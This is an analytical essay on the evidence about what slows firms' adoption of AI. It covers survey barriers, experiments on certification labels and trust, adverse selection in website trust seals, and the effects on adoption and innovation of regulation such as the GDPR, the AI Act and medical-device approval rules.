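Even an honest manager may not know what keeps a firm from using AI. A better test of whether a barrier matters is whether it separates firms that use AI from those that don't. In DSIT's survey, limited skills barely separated the two. About 60% of users said limited skills had once held them back, and 59% of firms with no plans to use AI said the same of their situation now. The lack of an identified use separated them much more clearly. It was a barrier for 81% of firms with no plans, but for no more than 40% of users before they adopted. This may mean that firms find the skills once they have a good enough reason to.

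Firms may also be more likely to report a barrier the closer they get to using AI. Denmark and Finland are among the EU's leaders in AI use, yet 15% of medium-sized firms in Denmark and 14% in Finland told Eurostat that they lacked expertise, compared with an EU average of 11%. More Danish firms had presumably considered AI seriously enough to notice that they lacked expertise.

Changes over time can mislead in a similar way. Among European firms that had considered AI but did not use it, the share citing data protection rose from 49% to 53% between 2024 and 2025. Firms may have become more worried, or firms without this worry may have started using AI and so left the group. If 50 of 100 such firms worry about data protection and ten of the other 50 start using AI, the share rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%, even though adoption has gone up and no firm has become more worried.

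Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get closer to causes by comparing 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They tested whether AI use was lower where more firms reported a given obstacle, after allowing for differences such as firm size. Over time, lower adoption became more strongly linked to a group of obstacles made up of lack of expertise, lack of data, incompatible systems and AI's lack of usefulness to the firm. Its link to a second group, made up of legal uncertainty and ethical and privacy concerns, weakened.

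This is some of the best evidence that legal and ethical doubts are becoming less important compared with practical difficulties. But Cette and colleagues warn that the causation could be reversed, because wider use of AI may itself create a shortage of skilled people. Their first group also combines a lack of skills with a lack of usefulness, and these two problems would call for different policies.

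Firms' reasons for adopting AI are not much more dependable than their reasons for refusing it. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what American businesses had told the Census Bureau with what happened later. Businesses apparently predicted whether they would use AI better than they predicted its benefits. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. Early adopters' stated reasons for using AI, however, did not consistently match the later results in their industries.

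An experiment can find causes that nobody mentions. During the European Central Bank's December 2025 survey, researchers told some randomly chosen firms how much their domestic competitors had invested in AI. About 80% of firms had underestimated the share of comparable competitors that were investing, by 18 percentage points on average. Ferrando and colleagues report that the firms that received the information raised their planned rate of AI investment by nearly two percentage points. Some firms may not carry out these plans. But because the choice of firms was random, the difference is hard to explain by skills, size or attitudes to risk.

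None of those firms could have told a pollster that they were holding back because they had underestimated their competitors. Distrust could be hidden in the same way. A firm that once saw a chatbot make a foolish mistake might conclude that it has no use for AI, and give that as its reason. To find out, researchers would have to show credible test results to some firms but not others, and compare how many in each group bought AI.

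## Do tests, labels and certificates raise trust and use?

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on individuals, though usually with hypothetical AI products. The results are easy to misread because the studies measured three different things. Stated trust is how far people say they trust a system, intended use is what they say they would do with it, and actual use is what they do when something depends on it. A nurse might rate their trust in a certified note summariser at five out of seven, say they would use it, and then read the full notes anyway. Raimondo's chain depends on actual use rising, but most of the studies measured only trust or intentions.

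### What people say they want

The British government commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) to find out how to talk to the public about assurance. Thirty-five people each took part in two online focus groups a week apart. In the first, they discussed AI and why they trusted other products. In the second, they considered four uses of AI, including facial recognition for unlocking a phone, which they saw as low-risk, and self-driving cars, which they saw as high-risk.

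Participants rarely looked into how a company had tested a product before they used it. They went by the brand, what friends used, or how professional a website looked. They liked certification because it offered another shortcut, and compared it to the British Lion mark on eggs. For most of them, knowing that a product was certified was enough. But they cared a great deal about who issued the certificate, and wanted an expert body that made no profit from AI. They liked "certified AI company" least of the certificates they discussed, because they assumed the company would be checking itself. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, similarly wanted a central scheme so that companies could not invent their own labels.

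Certification seemed to matter less when the risk was very low or very high. People already trusted facial recognition on their phones without it, while many would not get into a certified driverless car until they had seen others use one. People responded well to "safety testing", but "formal verification", a more rigorous method, sounded like jargon to them.

With only 35 participants, Thinks Insight & Strategy could not estimate how common these views are. The participants had also spent three hours talking about a subject most people never think about.

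The public's wish for safety rules is better documented. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between invented proposals that differed in several features, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects people's choices. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

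People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. It was weaker among people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs. These people probably also decide which AI products their employers buy.

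A minister could reasonably conclude that many voters would support safety rules, but not that they would use more AI under them. Some people who want strict rules use AI every day, and others would refuse it whatever the rules were. The proposals also did not mention a drawback, such as a three-month delay to a useful product.

### Labels on imaginary products

Several experiments have found that labels raise both stated trust and intended use. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels made them more willing to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. This is compatible with the focus groups' doubts about driverless cars, since a label can raise trust a lot without raising it enough for people to ride in one.

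De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, borrowed one of those scenarios. They asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to assess applications. Only some participants saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. Everyone then rated their intention to use such systems on a seven-point scale.

The label raised intended use by 1.1 points in the first experiment, which had 128 participants. In the second, with 232, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points and a label listing the criteria for trustworthy AI raised it by about 2.5. The effect was only about half a point in the third experiment, which had 846 participants, nearly all living in Britain, and included low-stakes products such as a music recommender. The third estimate is the most believable, because de Almeida and colleagues had recruited the earlier participants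 through social media and private messages, and most were young and lived in Germany.

Even half a point may overstate the label's effect. In the third experiment, the researchers told the comparison group that some AI systems had earned a certification label and that this one had not. Few real buyers of an uncertified product would see such a notice. The measured effect therefore includes both reassurance from the label and suspicion caused by the notice.

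People who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less. Certificates could therefore move users from uncertified products to certified ones without adding many users overall. That would improve safety if the certified products were safer, but it would do little to help a minister meet an adoption target.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted AI systems to have formal verification, even though they understood seals for it the least.

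Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came a little closer to measuring behaviour. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got no information about checks on the AI adviser. Another read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified it, and a third read that a mathematical proof had shown that it worked correctly. A fourth group got a certified human adviser.

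| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The three AI advisers did not differ statistically significantly in how much people trusted them or how much money people invested. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Investments varied so widely that the results are compatible with formal verification changing the average investment by anything from a drop of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000. The money was imaginary, so the experiment measured intended rather than actual use. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, but they did not trust it more.

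Differences in wording may partly explain why these studies disagree. The TÜV group also read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The label text that de Almeida and colleagues quote from their third experiment has no such warning. If so, a certificate may reassure people less when it states its limits.

Wording alone can change people's impressions of AI. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people think the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent, even though they had learned nothing about how well it drove. It did not significantly change their judgements of particular driving scenarios.

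### What people do when money depends on it

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) measured actual use by paying 330 people for correct answers. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

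Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones, so it worked like a test that some unreliable products pass. The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad.

| Bad systems out of ten | High-scoring systems that were good | Decisions handed to AI, both groups together | Extra correct answers per ten decisions among people who saw scores |
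|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The percentages follow from Erlei and colleagues' counts of decisions, and the last column from participants' earnings.

Seeing the scores had no significant effect on how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid the bad systems, so they got more answers right.

The table also illustrates how a certificate's value depends on the share of bad systems on the market. When three of the ten systems were bad, almost all high scores went to good systems, but when nine were bad, three out of four went to bad ones. In that case, most people would have done better answering for themselves.

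Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, with enough information to identify the good one for certain. They handed 58% of their decisions to AI, compared with about a third among people who had less information. So a test that is informative enough can raise use, at least in a laboratory. But they still made the other 42% of their decisions themselves, even though a system that was right 90% of the time was available. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Better tests would do little about overconfidence or the desire for control.

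Participants earned only ten pence for each correct answer, and the researchers explained what the scores meant. A hospital would have to interpret the scores itself and would lose far more from a bad choice.

Information can also help people who rely on AI too much. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a laboratory experiment on lie detection, people with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how poor the adviser was. A good adviser helped people whether or not they knew how good it was.

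Changing what people say about a system does not always change how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. Some of them saw one of three warnings. A basic notice that they were dealing with AI made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the system's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations, a small change, and made people slightly less likely to say they would return. But the warnings had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed them. If a reassuring label works the same way, it could improve poll answers but leave use almost unchanged.

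### How a trust seal attracted the wrong websites

Website seals provide a longer record of what happens when companies pay for certificates. From the late 1990s, TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display, eventually for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved trust, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a fresh email address into each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

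The study covered about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. It also remained among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

The same figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as a trustworthy one. In the worked example of a market for AI products, the test needed to favour reliable products by about the same ratio. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a customer who took the seal as evidence of that was wrong.

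TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it, so a bad site could get the seal fairly easily. Bad sites probably also had more to gain from it, because well-known companies already had their customers' trust. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, so it had little reason to be strict. It revoked two seals in ten years, according to its own fact sheet, which Edelman cites. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

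The problem grew over time. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were rated untrustworthy. This is lower than the 5.4% figure because it covers all members, including less popular sites. Edelman argues that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites then profited from it while customers were slow to notice. The history is approximate because it uses sites' later behaviour as a proxy for their behaviour at the time.

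TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog to an early version of the study. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. Edelman had named four bad sites that carried the seal. According to TRUSTe, two had left the programme, a third had appeared on the membership list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

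Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months, and that the mistaken listing had lasted at least 17 months. Edelman also doubted that any informed customer would want to deal with such sites.

TRUSTe's point about SiteAdvisor was fair, because a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking the seal's rules. But customers who saw the seal were unlikely to know that, so TRUSTe could have applied its privacy rules properly and still misled those who thought the seal covered a site's conduct in general.

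### Whether stricter checks pay

A rival seal from BBBOnLine was harder to get. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and go through a detailed evaluation. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine members in the study untrustworthy, or about 1%. That is too few sites to be confident that members were better than average, but they did not have TRUSTe's problem. The strict checks may have made the seal more accurate, but BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

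Edelman cites research by Baye and Morgan on price-comparison websites, where merchants with seals charged more without losing customers. This is evidence about actual use, and it suggests that buyers act on seals. But a seal does not have to be strict to have this effect. Bad websites presumably wanted TRUSTe's seal because it influenced customers.

Restaurants provide better evidence that buyers respond to real checks. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose restaurants with better grades. Supporters of AI testing hope for similar effects. But customers who switch restaurants do not increase the number of people eating out, so the claim that testing raises AI adoption needs separate evidence.

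Erlei and colleagues also describe public report cards on healthcare providers, which affected patients' choices but led some providers to select their patients. A provider can improve its score by avoiding people likely to do badly. An AI developer could similarly have its summariser evaluated only in hospitals with tidy records.

### Certifying results instead of procedures

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, propose that independent certifiers examine how an AI system affects people once it is in use. They say most existing schemes check a company's procedures or test a model in isolation, and concentrate on avoiding harm. Their certificate would combine a minimum standard of governance with independently verified evidence of benefit. Buyers and investors could then compare products and reward the better ones, which they cannot do when only sellers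 know the quality of what they sell.

Even good companies have reasons not to publish the evidence themselves. A developer that documents its product's faults gives useful material to competitors, regulators and people who might sue it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids those risks. Buyers also may not believe unverified claims.

This certificate might depend on how many allergies the note summariser missed on ordinary wards and how much staff time it saved. Those results are much closer to what a hospital wants to know than a benchmark score. There is also some evidence that people would respond to results. When Tausch and colleagues told participants whether their imaginary investments had made or lost money, trust changed substantially, whereas certification and formal verification made almost no difference.

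But good evidence about results can require very large trials. Suppose that a missed allergy harms one patient in 10,000, and that the summariser doubles this rate. A trial with 20,000 patients in each group would find, on average, two harmed patients without the summariser and four with it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A trial with a good chance of detecting the doubling would need more than 200,000 patients in each group. Savings in staff time would show up much sooner, so a certifier could end up with strong evidence of the benefit and almost none about the rare harm.

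The certificate would also arrive too late for the first hospitals, which would have to use the product to generate the evidence. These hospitals would probably have skilled staff, so the results might not hold elsewhere. Like other testing after release, this approach could not prevent irreversible harms.

Certifiers would also have to decide how to weigh benefits against harms. A summariser that saves nurses 100,000 hours and injures one patient may be worth using, but that is partly a moral judgement on which honest certifiers could disagree.

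Papakonstantinou and colleagues base their claim that the market would reward such a certificate partly on a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In the survey, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This suggests that investors might welcome help assessing them. However, these are the stated opinions of a small group that mostly funds AI companies and does not buy their products for hospitals.

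A certifier would also have to keep checking products after certifying them. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises research in which people lost more trust in unreliable AI if it was certified, because they had expected more of it. If that holds outside the laboratory, leaving a certificate on a product that has got worse could put buyers off more than never certifying it. Repeated checking is particularly difficult for AI because a developer may replace the underlying model several times before a large trial is finished. The certifier would then have to decide whether results from the old version apply to the one hospitals are using.

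## How much do safety requirements slow adoption?

Requiring safety tests could reduce adoption even if the results reassure buyers, because it may make products late, expensive or unavailable. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare firms that face a requirement with similar firms that do not. No such study seems to exist for AI safety tests, since few countries require them. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on managers' plans, laws in other fields, and three occasions in 2026 when people lost access to an AI product or had to wait for one.

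### How managers react to news of regulation

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested whether reading about regulation changes managers' plans for AI. The figures here come from an earlier version by the same four researchers, Lee, Larsen and colleagues' *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (2019). They surveyed 1,245 American managers in August 2019, all from firms with at least 50 employees in healthcare, transport or retail. Every manager first read that early adopters were benefiting from AI. About a fifth of them, the comparison group, then read that firms needed to think about strategy, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation. Each of the others read one of four messages:

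- A new general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would make firms disclose how they use AI and report its effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency.
- The regulator of the manager's own industry had plans for AI. Healthcare managers, for example, read about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- Existing law could already make a firm liable for negligent use of AI or for discrimination in hiring.
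- California's new privacy law would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from 0 to 10 or more. The average answer was 3.4.

| Message | Change in planned processes, all firms | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 (−16%) | −19% | −11% |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 (−11%, not significant) | −16% | −3% |
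| Existing law | −0.62 (−18%) | −21% | −10% |
| Data privacy law | −0.44 (−13%) | −21% | −2% |

All four reductions were statistically significant among small firms, defined as those with annual revenue below $10 million, but none was significant among large firms. Each group contained only about half the managers, so the true gap between small and large firms could be much narrower than it appears.

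The reminder about existing law had the largest effect, although it announced no new requirement. Managers apparently had not thought much about liability before the survey mentioned it. Even if a government dropped all its plans for new AI rules, firms could still hesitate once their lawyers explained the existing ones. The result also complicates the argument that legal certainty increases adoption. Managers learned that they could be liable but not how to avoid it, and this partial knowledge made them more cautious.

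The small firms' reaction to the general law was probably partly mistaken. The bill covered firms with annual revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so most firms with revenue below $10 million would have been exempt, but the message didn't mention this. Exempting small firms protects adoption only if they know about the exemption. Congress had also not passed the bill by the time Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* summarised the findings.

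Lee and colleagues concluded that rules from an industry's own regulator reduce adoption less than a general law does, but their data do not establish this. The two estimated effects differ by less than 0.2 of a process, and each estimate could easily be wrong by half a process. The message about regulators also covered very different policies. Transport managers, for example, read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, which is not a safety requirement.

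Healthcare managers, however, read about a plan close to the minister's testing law, under which the FDA would examine AI products and approve their performance before companies could sell them. Reading this reduced the number of processes in which they planned to use AI by only about 3%. The estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring, since it is compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 16% rise. But it provides no evidence that requiring approval before sale deters healthcare managers more than other kinds of regulation do.

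All four messages also increased the importance managers attached to safety and accidents by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Managers who read about the general law planned to spend about three percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, and less on training staff to use AI. Their total budgets did not fall detectably. Some of the drop in adoption may therefore reflect firms choosing more carefully where to use AI. If a hospital dropped a plan for an unreliable summariser after thinking harder about accidents, that would count as lost adoption in this experiment, even though patients would be better off.

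The experiment measured intentions, as Brookings points out. The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey and answered just after reading the message, whereas a real firm would have months to consult lawyers and suppliers. Some answers are also hard to believe. About 77% of the managers said their businesses used machine learning in 2019, well above the 55% of large EU firms that used any AI in 2025.

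The managers also answered three years before ChatGPT came out, when adopting AI usually meant a deliberate project in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Today a nurse can start using a chatbot without asking anybody, so a manager's caution may have less effect on how much staff use AI. That caution probably still matters for a product that a hospital has to buy and connect to its records.

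### What British firms told the regulators

More recent evidence comes from *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), a report from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work. It draws on a survey of businesses and interviews with senior people in government, regulators, AI suppliers and firms that use AI, and concludes that "much of the real delay is organisational". In the interviews, the best predictor of successful adoption was a decision by a firm's leaders to make AI the default way of working. A global law firm, for example, gave all its staff access to AI from the first day, pressed reluctant teams to use it, and made it easy to ask the legal and risk teams questions early.

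The interviews also include a clear case of regulation holding back products. British law restricts who may give certain kinds of legal advice, and companies were unsure when an AI tool's research becomes such advice. This uncertainty affected how they designed and marketed their products, and whether start-ups pursued a product at all. Lawyers described spending heavily on interpreting guidance and negotiating contracts while the case law was still changing.

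The people responsible for compliance mostly wanted clearer advice, with worked examples and templates, and did not object to regulation as such. Providing that advice would be much cheaper for the state than repealing a law, and might do as much for adoption where the obstacle is vague rules. Safety checks also sometimes made adoption possible. Regulators adopting AI themselves used risk assessments to get permission to use powerful models. Without an assessment, a cautious organisation might have refused.

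The survey is less convincing than the interviews. DRCF reports that 88% of firms used formal standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. That is surprising because nearly half of the AI-using businesses in the UK government's data survey did not know of any AI guidance. DRCF may have reached unusually well-organised firms, or respondents may have interpreted "using a standard" loosely. The article does not give the number of firms surveyed. DRCF is also made up of regulators, so it has an interest in finding that regulation is not the main problem, although it states that the article does not represent its members' views.

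### One AI Act, very different rates of adoption

Other EU countries show gaps similar to the one between Denmark and Romania. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* also reports that 37.8% of businesses use AI in Finland and 35% in Sweden, but only 8.4% in Poland and 8.5% in Bulgaria.

Comparing AI adoption between EU countries cannot show how much the AI Act reduces adoption in all of them. If the Act had cut adoption by a fifth in every country, then without it 52.5% of Danish firms would use AI instead of 42%, and 6.5% of Romanian firms instead of 5.2%. In either case, Danish firms would be about eight times as likely as Romanian firms to use AI.

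The Act could also have contributed to the gap. Like small firms everywhere, Romanian firms may find the same duty harder to meet if they have fewer lawyers and engineers. Danish firms might also get clearer guidance from their national authorities. To find out, researchers would have to compare each country's adoption rates before and after a duty began, instead of comparing the two countries in a single year.

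Little of the Act applied in 2025. The EU had banned a few uses of AI, told companies to make sure their staff understood the technology, and begun to apply duties to developers of general-purpose models. Most duties for high-risk uses had not yet taken effect, and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The 2025 figures therefore mostly describe firms that were either waiting for the law or ignoring it.

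AI adoption across the EU rose from 13.5% to 20% in a single year while parts of the EU's AI Act were taking effect. According to Stanford figures cited by The Next Web, Danish firms use AI more than American firms on average. So the Act as it stood in 2025 did not prevent rapid growth or high adoption, though both might have been higher without it.

The Next Web also cites industry analyses in which British and EU developers blamed the Act for launch delays in nearly six in ten cases. That is a large share for a law whose main duties had not yet taken effect. Some developers may have delayed products because they expected the duties, which would be a real drawback of the law. Others may have used the Act as an excuse for products that were late for other reasons.

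Better evidence should be possible once the high-risk duties apply. The Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not software that drafts advertisements, so researchers could follow firms that use both. If these firms stopped adding screening tools when the duties began but kept adding drafting tools, the Act would be a likely cause. The comparison would still miss firms that gave up on screening tools years earlier because they expected the law.

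### The effect of data protection law on apps

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, so researchers have had time to study it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases then fell by 47%.

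The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so developers gave up on more than their worst ideas. Janßen and colleagues explain that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some successes. They estimated that the lower rate of new launches would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

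Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with newer versions of Android, and it later removed those whose developers had not updated them. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the law applied there too. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the revenue from Google's store, which makes it harder to believe that a European law drove out a third of all its apps.

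This is a serious problem for the headline figure, because Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps outside the law's reach. But they also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's clean-up cannot explain these answers. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher. The law probably reduced the number of apps, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

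A testing law for AI might work differently from the GDPR, which raised developers' costs and also restricted the use of personal data for advertising. Of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen. A testing requirement would also add a cost, but developers could still earn as much as before from a product that passes. But testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities may cost far more than updating an app's privacy policy.

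### The effect on investment

Unlike the app study, studies of investment have a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. After the law took effect, EU companies made fewer investment deals and raised less money. The effects were strongest for companies that were newer, worked with data, or sold to consumers. PR Newswire's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, a press release about the research, reported that the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 33.8%.

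These figures may overstate the total loss, because some of the money went elsewhere. Suppose investors make 100 deals each in the EU and the United States, then move ten from the EU to the United States. The EU now has 90 and the United States 110. Someone who uses the American figure to estimate how many deals the EU would have had without the law will conclude that the EU lost 20, although it lost ten and the world lost none. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that investors shifted towards companies closer to home, and that American investors made fewer deals in the EU.

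A deal that moves to California is still a loss for a European minister, but it matters less for adoption, since European firms can buy the Californian company's product. The exception is a product that nobody outside Europe would bother to make, such as a summariser for Romanian hospital notes.

The law affected investment considerably less between its adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than it did afterwards. Investors seem to have reacted mostly when the law began to apply, although uncertainty about a coming law can also delay investment. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, the EU's rapid growth in AI use in 2025 does not indicate what will happen when the high-risk duties start.

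### Medical devices and the price of being first

Medical devices are a closer parallel to the minister's testing law, because a company has to show a regulator evidence about a risky device before selling it. Ariel Stern studied three decades of American approvals of high-risk devices in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first device of a new type took 7.2 months (34%) longer to get approval than the next one, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

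Stern's thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), reports that whether a technology was new made little difference to the extra time once Stern allowed for whether its FDA category was new. To test whether the extra time went into understanding new technology, Stern looked at devices that the FDA had put in a new category although it already knew the technology. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the 1980s. In the late 1990s it created new categories for modified designs, such as one with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first devices in these later categories still faced a delay.

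The delay seems to have come largely from uncertainty about what an application should contain. When the FDA published guidance on how it would judge a type of device, later approvals became faster. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the reductions for four types:

| Device | Reduction in approval time after guidance |
|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 6.6 months |
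| Stents for blood vessels | 5.5 months |
| Catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue | 4.9 months |
| Heart valves | 2.8 months |

The guidance may not fully explain the faster approvals. The FDA had to learn something about each type of device before it could write the guidance, and that experience might have sped up approvals anyway. Still, the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone was not enough to speed them up.

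This is probably the best evidence that a government can make a safety requirement less burdensome without making it less strict. It also gives reason for concern about AI, because developers of frontier models are nearly always first with something and the people testing them are still working out what to measure. A testing law that took effect before anyone had published the criteria would delay every developer in this way. Small companies would suffer most. They accounted for only 7% to 17% of the firms that were first to market with a new type of device, compared with 36% to 55% for new drugs, where the approval process is better established.

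In Europe, testing may account for little of the time it takes to approve a medical device. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that companies now wait a median of 19 to 22 months between applying for a certificate and receiving it, long enough for a frontier AI model to become obsolete. A substantial part of this time goes to checks before the technical assessment starts and to issuing the certificate after it ends. The figures come from a voluntary industry survey, and some are inconsistent with each other. But if they are roughly right, a minister who wanted faster approvals could start by reducing the paperwork.

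### When more testing helps a market

Europe has traditionally required less evidence than the United States before a medical device goes on sale. Grennan and Town used this difference in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* to estimate how much testing is best, given that it delays products but shows doctors which ones work. In their model, the market shuts down without information from required tests, because the devices are too risky to use. They found that American policy was close to the best compromise, and that more testing before sale could have increased the benefits of the European market by 20%.

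This supports the claim that a requirement can help a market as well as slow it down. But the numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how doctors learn. They also required data on real devices under two regimes, and no comparable data exists for AI yet.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about American requirements. It is a summary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. The study compared types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with types for which it had not. Relaxing the rules increased the quantity and quality of new technology, especially from small and inexperienced firms. According to the summary, deregulation also lowered prices and could make products safer.

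Both studies could be right. The FDA presumably relaxed its rules for devices it had come to regard as fairly safe, so doctors would learn little from more testing. For a new and risky device, they might learn from the same test whether to use it at all. By this reasoning, the hospital's summariser might need a demanding test when it first appears and a much lighter one for routine updates. If a government required the original test for every version, it would face the drawbacks that Rogers found without getting much of the benefit that Grennan and Town describe.

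### Anthropic's forced withdrawal

In 2026 some users lost access to AI products for safety or security reasons, but not because of a testing requirement. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). To ensure compliance, the company cut off all its customers. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

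In the earlier example, 100 hospitals lost 300,000 hours of staff time to a three-month test before release. If their summariser had been running on one of these models, with no substitute, they would have lost about 63,000 hours to the 19-day withdrawal. But hospitals waiting for a new product still have the staff and routines to work without it, while hospitals that lose one overnight may have already moved those staff to other work. Afterwards, they may also pay for a second supplier or avoid using AI for anything urgent, and these effects could last much longer than 19 days.

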